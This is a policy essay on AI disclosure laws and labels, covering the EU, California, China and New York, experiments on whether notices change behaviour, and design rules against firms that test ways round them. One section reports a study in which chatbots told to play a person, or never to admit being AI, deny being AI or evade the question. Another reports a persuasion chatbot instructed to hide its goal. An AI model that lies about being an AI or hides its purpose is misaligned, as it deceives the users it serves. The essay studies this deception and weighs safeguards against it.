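California's AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. Providers must put a hidden mark in the content, offer a free detection tool, and let users add a visible label that is clear, conspicuous and hard to remove. A marketing agency that wants its synthetic photographs to pass for real can therefore leave the label off, unless another law requires it.

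China has gone furthest in prescribing the label itself. Its labelling measures, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year together with a compulsory technical standard. The label must contain a term for AI and a word such as "generated" or "synthesized". On an image, the characters must be at least 5% as tall as the shorter side is long, or 54 pixels on a 1,080 × 1,920 image. On a video, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds.

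These numbers make a tiny or momentary label illegal, regardless of whether people notice it. The provider still chooses the typeface and colour, as long as the label is legible, and which edge or corner of an image to use. A two-second label at the start of a half-hour video covers about a thousandth of its length, and anyone who starts watching later will miss it. Chinese platforms must therefore check uploaded files for hidden marks and add their own notice. A provider may also supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the provider keeps records for at least six months.

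### What the firm still controls

The table compares the laws by who designs the message and whether anyone has to measure its effect on people.

| Law | What people must learn | When | Who chooses wording and position | Must the firm measure whether people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: conversations | They are dealing with AI | By the first interaction, with reminders in riskier settings | The provider | No |
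| EU: machine-readable marks | Nothing, unless they run a check | When they check | The provider | No, only whether software can detect the mark |
| EU: emotion recognition and biometric sorting | The system is operating | By first exposure | The deployer | No |
| EU: deepfakes and some texts | AI made or altered the content | By first exposure | The deployer, but code signatories must use the letters "AI" | No |
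| Twelve US states: companion chatbots | They are talking to AI | At the start, and in some states again later | Mostly the provider | Tobey and colleagues list no such duty |
| California: synthetic media | AI made or altered the content, if the user adds the label | On seeing or hearing the content | The provider, within a general standard | No |
| China: synthetic content | AI made the content | On the image or at the start of a video | The state sets key words, size and duration, and the provider picks the spot | No |

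Under the EU rules, deployers of emotion recognition have the most control over the notice, since they choose its words, medium and position and need not give a reason. Deployers of deepfakes choose the label's size, colour and corner, how often it reappears, and whether to add the clearer word. A deployer that only installs someone else's chatbot decides what surrounds the notice. In China, the provider of the AI system does most of the labelling, and a business that publishes the content must declare it as synthetic and use the platform's labelling tool.

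No law in the table standardizes the rest of the screen the way plain packaging standardizes the rest of a cigarette packet. A firm can put a compliant label next to a celebrity's face or a countdown timer. It can also give a chatbot a warm voice and sympathetic manner as long as the notice is clear. General consumer law may forbid some of these designs if they mislead people, but a regulator would have to bring that case separately.

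### Three gaps between a disclosure and its effect

Even if firms do not fight these rules, the disclosures may change little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three fallacies, each of which leaves a gap between disclosing information and protecting people. The paper covers laws that make AI developers describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013, not labels for users, but the same gaps appear in the rules on notices and labels.

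The specification gap is the difference between what a law is for and what it makes firms disclose. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes copyrighted work, but not which works, so an author can't use the statement to find out whether a particular book is included. The Commission says the chatbot notice under Article 50 should help people avoid relying too much on AI and decide how far to trust it, but firms only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. They need not disclose how often the system is wrong, or that they earn more when it recommends one product over another. Someone who reads the notice carefully still lacks most of what they would need to judge the system's advice.

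The enforcement gap arises when a law imposes a duty but no regulator is able to check compliance. Shen and colleagues point to American nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often treat as a model. When the FDA sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the agriculture department later stopped checking labels by random sampling. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and a violation costs at most $2,500. Article 50 has named authorities and far larger fines. Its visible labels are also easier to inspect than secret training data, because anyone can see whether a known deepfake carries one. Finding unlabeled deepfakes is harder, although machine-readable marks should help where they survive.

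The impact gap remains even if the disclosure is accurate and authorities enforce the requirement. To have an impact, a disclosure must be understood by people who have a real alternative, and their choices must push firms to behave better. Article 50 does not require a firm to offer a human instead of a chatbot. A customer whose bank answers every call with AI may notice and understand the disclosure and still have no human to talk to. Even the best-designed notice cannot change that customer's choice, so testing its design would show little.

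Firms may also respond by disclosing too much. Shen and colleagues cite reports that more products listed sesame after American law required food labels to declare it as an allergen, because firms were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. Article 50 could have a similar effect, since its fines target missing labels. A publisher could avoid them by putting "AI" on every picture, including photographs that software has barely touched, but readers could then no longer use the label to pick out deepfakes.

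## How have AI disclosures fared in practice?

Firms have more reason to neutralize an AI disclosure if it costs them a lot of sales. The best-known estimate of that cost comes from a 2019 experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues, who randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. According to *Machines vs. Humans*, undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of inexperienced workers.

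Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, ended the call sooner and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent as when they didn't know. Temple University's Fox School (2020), where Luo worked, publicized the study under a headline that chatbots can help improve sales as long as the firm does not reveal them.

The loss shrank when the disclosure came later. Firms in the EU can no longer delay it, because Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction. Customers who had used AI before also reacted less strongly. Far more people have now used AI, so the 2019 figure probably overstates what a firm would lose today.

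### What disclosure costs on Kickstarter

A more recent estimate comes from Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site that has required project creators since 29 August 2023 to state publicly whether and how they used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) used keywords to identify AI-related projects among 35,832 projects from the year before the rule and the year after. They then compared the change in those projects' results with the change in all the others'. After the rule, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than the comparison predicted.

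The keywords behind that estimate flagged about 5,300 projects over the two years, but only 1,220 projects disclosed AI use after the rule took effect. If the flagged projects were spread evenly over the period, about three in five of the later ones carried no disclosure. Either the rule did much more harm to the projects that disclosed than the average suggests, or something else explains part of the fall, such as backers tiring of AI projects that year.

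The wording of the disclosure also mattered. Among projects that ended after the rule began, those with vague disclosures raised about 85% less than projects with none, while those with detailed disclosures raised 54% to 59% less. A personal, candid tone made a similar difference. Projects did worse when their disclosures praised AI effusively or when they relied on AI for most of the work.

Because these were different projects, Wang and Liang also ran small experiments in which about 40 people read each version of a disclosure and rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale. A detailed disclosure scored 4.8 and a vague one 3.2. One that sounded authentic scored 4.3 and one that sounded impersonal scored 2.7.

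The result on detail is encouraging, because creators who test which wording raises the most money would be pushed towards clearer disclosures. The result on tone is less encouraging. Wang and Liang used ChatGPT to make real disclosures sound more or less authentic, and a creator could use it to sound more authentic without using less AI or telling backers anything new.

### When hiding AI pays

Creators can also leave the label off. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a video platform that requires creators to label AI content, detects some who don't, and penalizes them.

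Suppose an AI-made video would earn its creator $100 without a label and $50 with one, because viewers value labelled AI content half as much. The platform's software catches 60% of unlabelled AI videos, and viewers who learn that the creator hid the use of AI value the video a fifth less than if it had been labelled. Wu and colleagues use the 60% and one-fifth figures in their charts. A creator who hides the use of AI earns $40 if caught and $100 if not, or $64 on average. Hiding it is therefore more profitable than labelling unless the platform takes more than about $23 from each creator it catches.

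If viewers instead valued labelled content at 90%, an honest creator would earn $90 and a dishonest one about $83, so disclosing would earn more even without a penalty. Creators who use AI are therefore most likely to omit the label when their audience cares most about it.

In the model, the platform's most profitable penalty falls from a strong deterrent to a moderate one and then to zero as AI content gets better. Once that content is valuable enough, more accurate detection lowers the platform's profit, because labels make viewers watch less. Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from compulsory disclosure only when AI content is moderately good and saves a moderate amount of money. The model leaves out legal fines, which would give the platform and its creators another reason to comply.

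### A label that everyone saw and nobody needed

Disclosure does a firm little harm when it tells people something they already know. In the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI system that argued for a government policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

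Support rose by 12.6 points in the group that saw no disclosure and by 13.1 points in the group that saw the EU's "AI generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label changing support by more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who had seen the label, 97.8% remembered it, so placement was not the problem.

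The likely explanation is that participants already knew what the label disclosed. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. By contrast, many of the customers in the 2019 experiment had probably assumed that a person was calling.

A third group saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal. Support rose by 6.3 points, half as much as in the other groups. Participants also found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Article 50 does not require firms to disclose any of these instructions.

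Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cannot tell which part of the longer disclosure worked. Learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its purpose may have mattered more than learning the purpose. They also note that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a firm could misreport its chatbot's instructions. Because participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, the experiment cannot show how many people would have left after seeing either notice.

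### "Sponsored" labels in a chatbot

Disclosing a commercial motive had much less effect in Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

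Afterwards, participants named any books they thought the system had promoted. The last column shows the average share of those guesses that were right. People who had noticed no promotion count as zero.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Spotted the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
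| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels together lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A reduction of that size would offset only about a seventh of the chatbot's effect. The true reduction could be as large as 12 points, so the experiment does not show that the labels were useless.

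Participants may have had little reason to resist, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and those books were no worse than the others. A label on an overpriced loan might put more people off. But participants do not seem to have fully taken in the labels. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about 5 percentage points, even in the group that had already seen the labels.

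In the table, a chatbot that openly promoted books with labels got more people to choose them than one that tried to hide the promotion. A seller with results like these would lose little by disclosing sponsorship, so it would have little reason to neutralize the label.

### When a label does harm

A label that gives only the origin of a message can make people distrust good information along with bad. If AI writes 100 health posts, of which 90 are accurate and 10 are wrong, and a label makes one in five readers disbelieve any post it appears on, then nine readers will reject an accurate post for every one who rejects a false post.

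Wang and Liang cite a study by Tong and colleagues in which employees received performance feedback from AI. Those who found out that the feedback came from AI trusted it less and worried more about being replaced. They then learned less from it and did their jobs worse. Another study they cite found that people liked artworks less when they knew AI had made them. But in research by Schanke and colleagues, people still trusted a cloned voice after learning that AI had produced it.

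Reminders may also hurt people who turn to a chatbot for company. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, AI-written messages made people feel heard, but less so once they learned that a machine had written them. Lonely people who chat with a companion app every evening usually know it is software, so New York's reminder every three hours would give them no new information and might take away some of the comfort.

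But a user who has begun to believe that the companion is a real person may badly need the reminder. The study by Yin and colleagues looked at messages, not long relationships with a chatbot, so it gives a reason to worry that reminders harm lonely users, but does not show that they do.

### Do AI systems admit what they are?

Users who are unsure whether they are talking to an AI can ask. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether that works. They asked six text models 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", under 35 different system prompts, the hidden instructions a firm uses to set up a chatbot. They repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 answers per model.

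The team counted an answer as disclosure only if it clearly stated that the system was AI. Evasions and false statements, such as one model's claim to be "just a regular guy", counted as failures. Another AI model graded the answers, and its grades closely matched those of human checkers on a sample.

| Type of hidden instruction | Answers that admitted to being AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost all for most models, far fewer for Hume's EVI |
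| Play a person, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane | Under half for most models |
| Play the person and never break character | Fewer still |
| Play the person and never admit to being AI | Under 1.5% for every model |

The second row is the most worrying, because nobody in that test had asked the model to lie. A company could accidentally stop its customer service bot from admitting to being AI by giving it a name and an age. It could also do so deliberately, with one sentence in a prompt that customers never see. When the prompt forbade the model from admitting to being AI but also told it always to disclose, it admitted to being AI in fewer than a quarter of its answers.

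Gausen and colleagues also tested two of the systems by voice, with 42,000 spoken questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed that it was AI more often in speech than in text, while Hume's results were mixed. A phone call has no screen for a label, so callers depend on the system's answer much more than people typing on a website do.

The test used single questions in English, and newer models have since replaced several of those it covered, so its rates may not describe today's chatbots. The weakness it exposed still matters because a deployer who writes a chatbot's hidden instructions can undo a disclosure that the provider built in.

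Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", which means building a model to disclose that it is an AI when asked, in a way that a deployer cannot easily remove. A chatbot could still play a character and answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", but it would have to say it is an AI if asked "Are you a human?" Developers could train models to do this with the methods they already use to prevent harmful answers, or add a filter that detects the question and corrects the reply.

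Disclosure on request doesn't disrupt immersive role-play, whereas Gausen and colleagues think reminders at fixed intervals can. But it does nothing for people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears what sounds like their child's voice demanding ransom money.

### Medical disclaimers that faded away

Chatbots used to warn people fairly often that they were not doctors. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted statements that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor.

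| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so it is a weak baseline. That model's disclaimers were also badly distributed, appearing in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar decline in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not fit their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers on 26% to 69% of images, depending on image type, so the average across the four 2025 models would be about 10% even if the other three gave none. The decline for text questions is the more reliable finding.

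Developers may have removed the disclaimers because users found them annoying, or they may have disappeared as a side effect of training for fluent and confident answers. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, but the researchers could not determine why the disclaimers disappeared because companies do not publish how they train their models. They tested the models through the interface that software developers use, so they would have missed any warning shown on a chatbot's web page.

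The disappearance of medical disclaimers shows how quickly companies can drop a warning when they are free to. Article 50 does not require these disclaimers, so this is not a case of firms neutralizing a mandated disclosure. It is harder to say whether patients are worse off, since people soon stop reading a sentence that appears under every answer.

### Where platforms put the message

Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. The company has said the summaries will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. Gregory reported for the Guardian, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, that the summaries gave no such warning when people first saw medical advice. According to the version in the Irish Examiner, users had to click "Show more" and go to the very end of the additional text to find the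 warning, which was in smaller, lighter type.

This combines an extra click with a position at the bottom of the page. In the British savings trials, information on the back page of a letter had no measurable effect, and few people searching for a symptom are likely to read further than those customers did. Chat services make similar choices. Gausen and colleagues found that the notices on Claude and Character.AI were in small type in January 2026, and suggest that this may be deliberate, to keep the conversation immersive while technically meeting transparency rules.

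Meta made its AI label less specific. In May 2024 it began to put "Made with AI" on Facebook and Instagram posts, and photographers complained when the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Meta changed it to "AI info" in July. In September, for content that AI had only edited, it moved the label into a menu. "Made with AI" was misleading on retouched photographs, but viewers can't tell from "AI info" whether AI made the whole image or removed a speck of dust. The EU's own tests found that people understood labels better when they included a word such as "modified".

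YouTube, by contrast, has made its labels on realistic AI content more prominent. Under the rules it announced in 2024, described in *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, most AI labels sat in the expanded description, which viewers had to open. Only videos on sensitive topics such as health and elections also had a label on the video itself. In 2026, YouTube announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* that labels on realistic AI content would appear directly below the player, or on top of the picture in Shorts, its short vertical videos. Labels on animated or slightly altered content stay in the description.

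The new position of YouTube's AI labels is clearly better, but the labels still looked tiny, according to PC Gamer's *YouTube says it's making AI-generated content labels more prominent*. Feedbagel's *YouTube to display AI labels more prominently on photorealistic AI-generated content* quotes an outlet whose test in April found that YouTube had failed to label half of the videos made with Google's own AI generator.

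In May 2026 YouTube began automatically labelling videos when its software detects significant realistic AI use. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, but not from videos made with YouTube's own AI tools. YouTube says that a label alone does not affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money. That removes one reason for creators to hide their use of AI, though viewers may still avoid labelled videos.

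### New York's fixed sentence

New York gives firms less freedom over its notice on personalized prices. Since 10 November 2025, a business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the sentence "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The law firm Duane Morris explains that the notice must appear on, at or near every price it applies to, and at the same time as the price.

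Some sellers have complied with the law. TechSpot reported that New Yorkers shopping on Black Friday in 2025 saw the required sentence beneath the price. Proskauer, another law firm, describes it appearing in food delivery apps. Tech Policy Press mentions reports of it at DoorDash, Uber and Uber Eats, but cautions researchers against assuming that every company complies. A shopper who sees no notice cannot tell whether everyone gets the same price or the seller has left the notice out.

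In a letter of 8 January 2026, the state's attorney general argued that the grocery delivery company Instacart may be breaking the law by putting the sentence behind fine-print links and leaving it off product and category pages, according to Subscription Insider. This is an allegation made in a demand for documents, not in a lawsuit. If she is right, fixed wording was not enough to protect the notice, because Instacart could still choose where to put it.

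Even a well-placed disclosure gives shoppers little to act on, because it does not tell them whether they are paying more or less than other people or which data the seller used. Lawmakers have started to ban these prices rather than only require sellers to disclose them. The New York City Council voted overwhelmingly to prohibit companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reports that state legislators also sent the governor a bill to ban the practice for certain products and services.

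### Has anyone tested against an AI disclosure?

None of these cases contains direct evidence that a firm compared versions of an AI disclosure and kept the one that people ignored. The reports on AI Overviews and Instacart describe where a message appears, but not how the company chose that position. The attorney general asked Instacart about its tests, but those tests concerned prices. Sharma and colleagues measured a decline but could not explain it, and the changes by Meta and YouTube were public.

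A warning can be poorly placed because the designer never thought about it, because the firm wanted a clean page, or because an experiment showed which position lost the fewest clicks. Outsiders often can't tell which, and the evidence can take years to emerge. Amazon tested its clearer Prime pages in 2018, but the FTC's detailed account of those tests dates from 2023. Article 50 has applied only since August 2026, so similar evidence about AI disclosures may not be public yet.

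Firms that want to weaken AI disclosures may be able to rely on published research instead of running the first experiments themselves. That research already indicates that a late disclosure reduces sales less than an early one, that a personal tone makes the loss smaller, and that one hidden instruction can stop a chatbot from disclosing that it is an AI.

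## Which design rules hold up against a firm that keeps testing?

A firm can test only what a rule lets it change. In the earlier health warning example, testing did far less damage when a strict rule kept the variants alike. So how well a design rule holds up depends on what a firm can still vary while obeying it. Rules on wording and type size can stop a firm from hiding a notice but do little against Willis's other four methods. Some other rules work against more of these methods.

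### Fixed words

A prescriptive rule fixes what the firm must do, such as the exact words, size or position of a notice. Fixed words stop a firm from softening the message, and a format that allows no additions also stops it from padding the notice. The OECD cites theoretical work in which a firm that must disclose an undesirable feature adds irrelevant ones to overload the reader.

A rule that fixes only a disclosure's wording leaves the firm free to choose where it appears. That freedom is at issue in the Instacart dispute, and placement mattered a great deal in the British savings trials.

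Connecticut's required disclosure is more informative than New York's because it tells shoppers which way the price moved. From 1 July 2027, many businesses that use personal data to set a customer's online price must state "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", according to *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, a survey of state rules by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But the law also accepts "substantially similar language", so firms can still test different wordings.

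The rule doesn't apply to discounted prices either. Suppose a hotel website charges most guests $100 and charges $120 to those whose data suggest they will pay it. The second group should see the notice. If the site instead lists every room at $120 and gives the other guests a personal discount of $20, every guest pays the same as before, and the site can argue that it doesn't have to show anyone the notice. The state could argue that $120 is a sham list price, but it would have to prove that.

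Prescriptive rules have drawbacks too. A minimum height in pixels can't be applied to a phone call. A seller with customers in New York and Connecticut will have to show each state's residents a different sentence. People will also soon stop noticing a sentence that appears under every dish in a food delivery app. The OECD advises governments to prescribe as little as they can, especially where a firm's interests match the policy. That advice is weaker where the firm loses money when people read the message.

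Plain packaging is the best evidence for strict rules. It standardizes the rest of the pack as well as the warning, and Matthes and colleagues found no reports of companies complying in form only.

### One icon for everyone

A common icon stops each firm from inventing its own vague label and gives people only one sign to learn. The EU offers such an icon for AI content but lets firms design their own and choose the size and contrast.

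Native adverts look like ordinary articles or posts. The OECD describes a study by Amazeen and Muddiman in which people who recognized a native advert thought worse of the brand. The effect was weaker when people didn't recognize the advert despite its label. So a brand benefits when the label is there but people don't notice it. The OECD suggests this may explain why some publishers apparently made their labels less noticeable to please advertisers.

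An icon also doesn't stop firms from adding their own signs to the page. A publisher could put the official "AI" mark in one corner of a picture and its own "Checked by our editors" badge in another, as cereal makers put a tick on the front of a box whose nutrition table was on the side. A single icon doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented event unless firms add the extra word that the EU recommends.

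### Equal buttons

Rules that make refusing as easy as accepting prevent obstruction, the strongest tactic in the cookie experiments. In a small field experiment from *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), cited by the OECD, removing "reject all" from the first page raised the likelihood of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Farronato and colleagues estimate a smaller effect of about five points in ordinary browsing. Their estimate is the better guide to size because it comes from far more people and real websites.

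A firm can keep the buttons equally prominent and change what they do. In November 2023, Meta began asking Europeans to choose between accepting advertising based on their personal data and paying a monthly subscription. Both options were easy to find, but refusing the advertising cost money. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under a separate law on large platforms, the Digital Markets Act, because Meta had not offered an equivalent service that used less data.

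The website must also respect the visitor's choice. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* describes a check of 1,426 sites in which 12.3% sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had made a choice, which no rule about buttons would prevent.

A rule requiring equal prominence has little effect on AI notices, because they usually offer no choice. If a law gave bank customers a right to deal with a human, it could require equal buttons for "continue with AI" and "speak to a person". The bank could still assign one clerk to customers who choose a person and let the queue grow.

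### When and how often

If a timing rule ties the message to the decision, it can prevent the 15-second delay that made Adjerid's privacy notice ineffective. Rules that schedule messages by the clock are less effective. Under New York's law on companion chatbots, someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening sees the notice only at the start. They get 365 notices a year, all when the conversation has had the least chance to influence them.

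Lawmakers could instead require the notice whenever the companion offers something for sale. Users would see fewer notices, at times when they matter more. But the companion could say over dinner that it would love a new outfit, an hour before the shop screen appears with its notice.

Reminders also compete for attention. The OECD warns that people may overlook even a well-designed notice about personalized pricing if a more noticeable health warning appears beside it. Laboratory tests tend to miss this because they show one disclosure at a time, so the OECD recommends A/B tests in real settings. The improvement from Chrome's redesigned warning lasted, but most users rarely saw that warning, and no comparable test has been done on a notice that appears every evening.

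### A general ban on manipulation

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". The Act prescribes no particular layout, but Article 25 lists three practices on which the Commission may issue guidelines: making some choices more prominent than others, asking again after a person has already chosen, and making a service harder to leave than to join.

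This wording could reach all five of Willis's methods, including designs nobody has thought of yet. But the article covers only online platforms that publish what their users supply, such as social networks and marketplaces, and it exempts the smallest ones. It doesn't cover a bank's customer service chatbot or a shop that sells only its own goods.

Article 25(2) excludes practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. Cookie banners and most sales tricks aimed at consumers therefore still fall under those older laws. The directive is also a general standard, so these designs are still regulated, but a regulator has to work out which law applies before it can act.

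The Commission used Article 25 against X, formerly Twitter. The site's blue tick once meant that staff had checked who owned an account. X then began giving the tick to anyone who paid, so users could no longer rely on it to judge whether an account was genuine. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for this. The tick worked as a shortcut, like the one on the cereal box, and a rule on the wording of notices would not have covered it. The Commission had opened its case in December 2023, and X kept the design throughout the investigation.

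### Apple's tracking prompt

All the rules above let the firm design its own screen. Apple ended that for one question in April 2021, when iOS 14.5, an update to the iPhone's operating system, introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT). An app that wants to track people across other companies' apps and websites must now ask through a box that the phone displays. Apple sets the question and the two answers, "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". Unless the user agrees, the app can't read the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps.

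Apple's change is enforced immediately because enforcement is part of the software. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage*, a study of the change in 19 countries, contrasts this with privacy laws such as the GDPR, which are generally enforced much later, if at all.

Developers still write one line of Apple's tracking prompt, the explanation of why the app wants to track people. Apple's rules forbid text that pressures users, but *ATTention Please!* (Mohamed, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2024), an investigation of these prompts, points out that developers have a financial motive to bend those rules.

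The screen just before the box matters more. An app can show Apple's box only once, so its developer wants to save it for people who will probably say yes. Without other rules, an app could first ask the question on its own screen, with the options "Yes" and "Not now". Only people who tapped "Yes" would see Apple's box, and the app could ask the others again a week later. Apple's design guidelines prevent this by allowing only one button on a screen before the box. That button must lead to the box and may not be labeled "Allow". Apps also may not offer rewards for agreeing or show a picture of the box with the developer's preferred answer marked.

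Developers can still choose the moment, the colours and the argument. A game could ask right after a player wins, a moment MediaBrix used to sell to advertisers. So Apple has limited what developers can test but not ended the testing, and even that required it to regulate what surrounds its own prompt.

### What the prompt achieved

Apple's tracking prompt changed what apps did even before users answered it. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) compared versions of the same iPhone apps from before and after the change. In both periods, 50.8% of the apps contained the library needed to read the advertising identifier, but afterwards only 24.7% declared the permission they now needed to ask for it. About half of the apps that could once have read the identifier therefore could not request it. Some developers may have been slow to update, but many seem to have preferred giving up the identifier to asking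 for it.

Farronato and colleagues report that about 44% of iPhone users agree to tracking, compared with more than 60% who accepted cookies on their neutral banner. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since Apple's question uses the word "track" and a cookie banner usually doesn't. The comparison is rough because the two groups also differed.

If 44% of users agreed in every app that could ask, and all apps had the same number of users, the identifier would now be available in about a fifth of the cases where it used to be (0.486 × 0.44 = 0.21). Popular apps probably ask more often, so the true share may be higher.

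As with cookie banners, opt-in rates for Apple's prompt depend on which users a company counts. AdExchanger's *ATT Opt-In Rates*, an article in an advertising trade publication, explains that people can refuse all tracking requests at once in the phone's settings. The phone then reports a refusal for every app, including apps that never show the prompt. If 20 of an app's 100 users have done this, and the other 80 see the prompt and 36 of them tap "Allow", the opt-in rate is 45% among users who saw the prompt and 36% among all users.

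After a user refuses tracking, an app can still try to recognize the phone by combining details such as its model, language and settings. Apple forbids this, but its permission box cannot prevent it. Over the same period, the average number of other permissions per app, such as access to the camera or location, rose from 4.3 to 4.7. This is weak evidence that apps were looking for substitutes, because new features may explain the rise.

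### The platform's own interest

A third party that controls the message can favour itself. Apple defines tracking as linking data from different companies, so its own use of App Store data to sell advertisements does not trigger its tracking prompt. The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025. It accepted the aim of protecting privacy but found that the prompt's design harmed other companies more than that aim required. Other developers often had to show both Apple's prompt and a separate consent request, so users had to agree twice but refuse only once. Apple did not ask for consent in its own apps until iOS 15, released in September 2021. Italy's competition authority fined Apple almost €100 million over the prompt in December 2025.

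An app company has an interest in a weak tracking prompt, while Apple has an interest in a strong one that applies to its competitors. Apple's bias is less harmful to users, but it lasts only as long as Apple's interest does, and Google's position with Chrome is quite different. A law could reduce the problem by fixing the prompt's text and applying it to the platform's own products. A browser-wide choice on cookies would need the same requirements.

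For AI content, the third party could be a browser or social network that reads the machine-readable marks required under Article 50 and displays the label itself. The publisher would lose control of the label's size, colour and position, but would have an incentive to strip out the marks. Browser makers that sell image generators would also be labelling their own output. Conversations are harder to label, because a phone network or operating system can't easily tell whether a caller is a machine.

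### Disclosure inside the model

Gausen and colleagues propose "disclosure by design", in which a model admits to being an AI when someone asks. This would stop a deployer from switching off the admission with a hidden instruction. Because the disclosure is built into the model, it would also work in phone calls and other settings that have no room for an icon. It is one of the few rules that applies to sales talk, because the model makes the correction during the conversation.

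But the provider still decides how the model answers. "I'm an AI, and I understand you better than most people do" is an honest reply that may keep a lonely user talking for another hour. A provider that tests several honest replies and keeps the one that produces the longest conversations has started to neutralize the disclosure again. A deployer can also switch to a model without the training, or undo the training in a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Gausen and colleagues tested ordinary models, so their results do not show how long a specially trained model would keep answering honestly if deployers repeatedly tried to stop it.

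When an AI agent books a hotel for a customer, the agent reads the fee notice, so type size no longer matters. The hotel may instead test which page layouts lead agents to miss the fee. The OECD recommends machine-readable disclosures, which would let the hotel supply the fee as data and leave its presentation to the customer's software. The hotel would no longer control the layout, but the customer would depend on whoever built the agent, who may earn commission on bookings.

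### How much a US notice may say

American lawmakers cannot simply choose the most effective notice, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. When a law makes a firm disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own goods or services, courts apply a fairly lenient test from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*. The law survives if it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A law that restricts what firms say faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to directly advance a substantial government interest without restricting too much speech.

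The National Retail Federation, a trade association, challenged New York's required notice on personalized prices under the First Amendment. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the challenge on 8 October 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, reproduces his opinion at length in *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (2025).

The retailers conceded that their members use algorithms and customers' data to set prices, so the sentence is true wherever the law requires it. But they argued that it misleads by making algorithms sound dangerous. Rakoff compared this with a case about a warning that a chemical was "known" to cause cancer, where the word had a technical legal meaning that ordinary readers would miss. The retailers could not point to any such word in New York's sentence, and Rakoff called their predictions about shoppers' reactions "entirely speculative".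 To get evidence, a retailer would have to test the notice on customers, and might then have to reveal how much it affects sales.

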